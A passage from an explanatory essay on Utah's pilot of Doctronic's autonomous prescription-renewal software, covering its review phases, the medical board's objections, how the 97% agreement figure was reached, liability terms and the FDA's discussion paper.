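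The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how the software renews prescriptions. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database of dispensed medicines, and asks her whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines and allergies. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid.

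The software must pass a case to a physician if the patient's answers conflict, the case is too complex or the patient's condition suggests a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists see a label on each renewal that identifies it as the work of an AI system.

Physicians review fewer of the renewals as the pilot goes on.

| Phase | Requests | What physicians review |
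|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 in each group of medicines | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later ones | A sample of 5–10% each month |

The original agreement required 250 patients in total for phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now reach 250 patients separately, and the office must approve each move to phase two. This is an improvement, since renewing allergy tablets correctly 250 times doesn't show that the system can renew blood thinners correctly. The company's account of phase two is looser than the agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample in that phase.

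### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service had opened. In a letter dated 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a new assessment, and that patients who renew without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. For example, the board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer since her last visit (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

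State officials refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), arguing mainly that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answered the request to suspend phase one, but the board was also concerned about what would happen once the review stopped. Medical specialists had examined the plan before launch, and the state has since set up a working group with the board. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, wrote to the board in June to press for strong safeguards.

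The more difficult problem is that the software lacks information about the patient. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a full health record as a clinical narrative and the Surescripts data as a fill record. The fill record contains no blood tests, blood pressure readings or notes from a recent hospital stay. If a doctor told the patient to stop a drug last week, the database could still list the prescription as active.

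The office argues in its defence that many ordinary renewals are no better informed. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so strictly requiring a health record could exclude the people who most need the service. The office concedes that the comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist at least sees the patient, and past results matter most in long-term illness. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, but allow them to decline both.

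This reasoning assumes that the listed medicines are safe to renew without test results. The office states that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it includes metformin and levothyroxine, and the same memo names kidney tests for metformin and thyroid tests among the results that a full record would supply. The software asks whether the patient has had her tests, but she may not know the results. Researchers who criticised the pilot in *JAMA Internal Medicine* wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026).

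The state has dealt with some of the riskiest drugs one by one. It removed flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, for headaches. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the office proposed questions about bruising, bleeding, planned operations and new painkillers. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The patient would also need current laboratory results on file, a physician's visit after about 90 days and further reviews twice a year. The software would therefore handle little more than the refills between visits, which is probably the right amount of autonomy for drugs that can cause a brain haemorrhage.

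### What the 97% means

Doctronic reports 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. The agreement figure comes from the first five months, when the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The published percentages correspond to roughly the following numbers per 1,000 cases.

| Step | Cases |
|---|---|
| Software recommends renewal | 720 |
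| First physician agrees | 655 |
| First physician wants more information, but a second physician would renew | 43 |
| Neither physician would renew on that information | 22 |
| Software passes the case to a physician | 280 |
| Physician agrees that it should have | 193 |
| Physician considers it overcautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. The company reaches 97% by also counting those that only the second physician supported. A second opinion is reasonable, since disagreement between two doctors is normal, but only the objections received one, so the procedure could raise the 91% but never lower it. If a second physician had also checked the 655 approvals, she would presumably have objected to some of them.

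The reviewers were also the company's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. Their agreement shows that a doctor would draw the same conclusion from the same facts, but it can't reveal a fact missing from that information, such as an ulcer the patient didn't mention.

The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it was in no rush to reduce the unnecessary referrals and called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. One of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save physicians' time, but it would also change the software after the review meant to establish its safety.

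In October, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published data that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. That share is hard to reconcile with a system that recommends renewal in 72% of cases, though the figures may count different things, since a request can also fail because the patient doesn't prove her identity or gives up halfway.

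Two physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern in 13 of the reviewed renewals. If those 13 were among the fewer than 600 that the AI completed, the rate was above 2%. In phase one the physicians were there to stop such renewals, so the figure doesn't mean that 13 patients were harmed. But in phase two the prescription would already have gone to the pharmacy. Ten volunteer clinicians are now helping the state check the company's figures.

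About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence that patients were better off. It had postponed most measurements of patient benefit until later phases. An outside team had also found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the chatbot.

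### Stricter terms, and more pilots

Utah set clearer conditions for Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for some psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Patients with signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect are sent to a clinician immediately. Doctronic's original agreement lists what the company must measure but sets no thresholds. Doctronic's agreement rates of 91% and 97% would both have fallen short of Legion's thresholds, though the two pilots cover different drugs and may not count agreement in the same way.

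Utah has meanwhile moved beyond renewals, with pilots for acne care and for physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Nolla Health's acne software may diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams, so it may start treatments, whereas Doctronic may only continue them. Outside evaluators will also run clinical and technical checks on new proposals.

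Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, had warned of this kind of "scope creep". In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she accepts that most of Doctronic's medicines are low-risk, but observes that one approved use of AI quickly leads to much wider use than anyone planned. Expansion can be reasonable, since an acne cream is safer than a blood thinner and each new pilot has its own agreement. The danger is that officials treat the first pilot's existence as evidence for the next, even though it has yet to show a benefit.

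The first 12 months of Doctronic's agreement ended in October 2026, and the state can extend it up to twice, by a year each time. In November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open.

### Who answers when no doctor decided?

Malpractice law is based on whether the doctor met the standard of care, but when software is used autonomously, no doctor makes the decision. In a 2019 policy, the American Medical Association said that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses and carry insurance for them. The maker of LumineticsCore does both. This makes sense, because the clinic's staff can't tell whether the software has read a retina correctly, while the company can test it, improve it and spread the cost of its errors over all its customers. The clinic is still responsible for what its staff do, such as telling a patient that she needs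 a specialist.

Doctronic began with nearly the opposite terms. When the state's AI office reviewed them in May, it found a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the clause and lifting the cap for renewals, reasoning that the company was exercising the clinical judgement that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. But at the end of August, the critics in *JAMA Internal Medicine* still described terms that capped damages, sent disputes to individual arbitration and denied any physician-patient relationship.

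Utah now forbids companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Patients keep their right to sue. Mello notes that the courts haven't settled who is liable for AI errors, mostly because nobody has brought such a case.

The state also emphasises that every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, but this provides less accountability than it seems to. Under the original agreement, the licensing division won't discipline a physician whose only reliance on the AI was being the named prescriber and who had no direct contact with the patient. That is fair, since she didn't make the decision, but it means her name mainly helps the pharmacy process the order. She lacks nearly everything that explicit oversight requires. The agreement also exempts Doctronic from a telehealth provider's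 usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient. The company must log the software's decisions, but an injured patient might have trouble getting the log.

### The FDA's discussion paper

Doctronic's founders consider their service part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The FDA regulates devices, and the exemption Congress created in 2016 covers only software that advises a health professional, not software that renews a prescription by itself. Perrone reports that the founders wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, and that the agency hasn't authorised any AI chatbot and plans a hands-off approach.

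In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper weighs how independently a device acts against the harm a wrong output could do. This approach is closer to Miller and Gardner's 1997 proposal than to the current review test for decision support.

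If regulators consider both a program's independence and the harm it could do, one that renews allergy tablets without a doctor could reasonably face lighter rules than one that only recommends a blood thinner dose to a hurried doctor. But the harm of a wrong output depends on the patient as well as the drug. Ibuprofen, which is on Doctronic's list, is harmless for most people but dangerous for someone with failing kidneys. A regulator would have to judge the program by the patients it might wrongly accept, and a general chatbot may accept almost anyone.

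Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants AI regulation to borrow from how states regulate doctors. He told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human, and he argues for common national standards that AI must meet before it practises. An examination would help set a minimum standard. However, licensing also relies on a doctor's years of supervised work and fear of losing the licence, and software has no equivalent of that fear.

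### Whole cases for the machine, whole cases for the doctor

Autonomy is often presented as a way to save money, but it may also prevent errors. Clinicians can make good advice worse when they review it, so it might be better to let the software handle some cases alone and leave the rest to clinicians. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2023 from an experiment with radiologists, who gave the AI's predictions too little weight and didn't account for how much those predictions overlapped with what they already knew. Unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was rarely best for them to work on the same case as the AI.

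Suppose a program sorts 1,000 patients into 600 clear cases and 400 difficult ones. It is wrong in 1% of the clear cases and 15% of the difficult ones, while doctors working alone are wrong in 3% and 8% respectively. As in the earlier model of review, doctors reviewing the program's advice reject 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones.

| Arrangement | Errors in clear cases | Errors in difficult cases | Total | Cases a doctor sees |
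|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 18 | 32 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Program alone | 6 | 60 | 66 | 0 |
| Doctors review the program | 32 | 41 | 73 | 1,000 |
| Program takes clear cases, doctors take the rest | 6 | 32 | 38 | 400 |

With these invented numbers, the divided arrangement has the fewest errors and leaves doctors with 60% fewer cases. They could spend some of the time saved on the difficult patients. Different numbers could change the result. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than radiologists without it, so combining radiologists and AI sometimes works.

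The division depends on sorting cases correctly, and a wrong allergy entry can make a dangerous case look clear. Doctors who see only difficult cases may also lose their sense of what an ordinary one looks like, and trainees may never develop it.

Rare errors are a more serious objection, because the trials that justify autonomy are usually too small to detect them. If a renewal service made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 requests, there would be a 78% chance that the first 250 contained none, and a 29% chance that the first 1,250 contained none. If the service then grew to 10,000 renewals a month, it would make about ten dangerous mistakes in that time, and a 5% sample would miss all of them in about 60% of months. Doctors make rare mistakes too, and nobody samples most of their refills, but a fault in shared software reaches far more patients than one doctor's bad habit.

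Access is the best argument for autonomy and also a reason for concern. The eye examination finds more disease because more patients get examined, and a renewal at midnight helps someone who can't take time off work. Utah's AI office cites an estimate that patients not taking their medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. However, Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports Mello's concern that patients who no longer visit a doctor for renewals will lose a chance to receive preventive care. The software adds care for people who have no doctor, but it may replace the only visit that a patient with a doctor makes all year. A fair test would measure the two groups separately and count missed diagnoses as well as faulty renewals.

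### Does autonomy need less predictability?

With autonomous software, unlike assistive software, nobody checks each case, so nobody needs to foresee which ones are likely to be wrong. No one could have identified in advance the 25 patients whose retinopathy LumineticsCore missed. The FDA still authorised it because the company had measured its error rate and a missed patient should have another test within a year.

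Autonomy makes other demands stricter. If a bug multiplies a dose by ten, a doctor may catch it in assistive use, but in autonomous use only the software's own limits and the pharmacist can stop the error from reaching the patient. The system must also detect cases outside the range it has been tested on, so its designers have to foresee this kind of error and write a rule for it.

The ordering version of the antibiotic adviser, which sends its choice straight to the pharmacy, might need terms like these before a hospital could reasonably use it:

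| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with pneumonia who are stable and have normal kidney function |
| Limits | Six drugs from the hospital's guideline, at standard doses |
| Question before every order | "Has an antibiotic ever made you ill?", whatever the record contains |
| Rules for calling a doctor | Any reaction to an antibiotic, a kidney test more than 24 hours old, or a request from the patient, nurse or pharmacist |
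| Monitoring | A pharmacist re-examines 50 random orders a week, and the hospital investigates every serious reaction |
| Stopping rule | One dangerous order that the rules should have caught returns the software to the single-drug version, in which a doctor must accept each order |
| Liability | The manufacturer insures the software's choices, and a named doctor is responsible for running the service |

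Under these terms, the seventy-year-old woman with pneumonia and poor kidney function would go to a doctor at once. If her kidneys were healthy, the software would ask about past reactions, she would mention the one to penicillin, and that would send her case to a doctor. A hurried doctor using the single-drug version might have relied on the record instead of asking, so the autonomous system could be safer for her.

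But pneumonia often makes older people confused, so she might answer "no". The hospital could add a rule that sends every confused patient to a doctor, but someone would have to think of it beforehand, and the software or the bedside nurse would have to recognize that she was confused.
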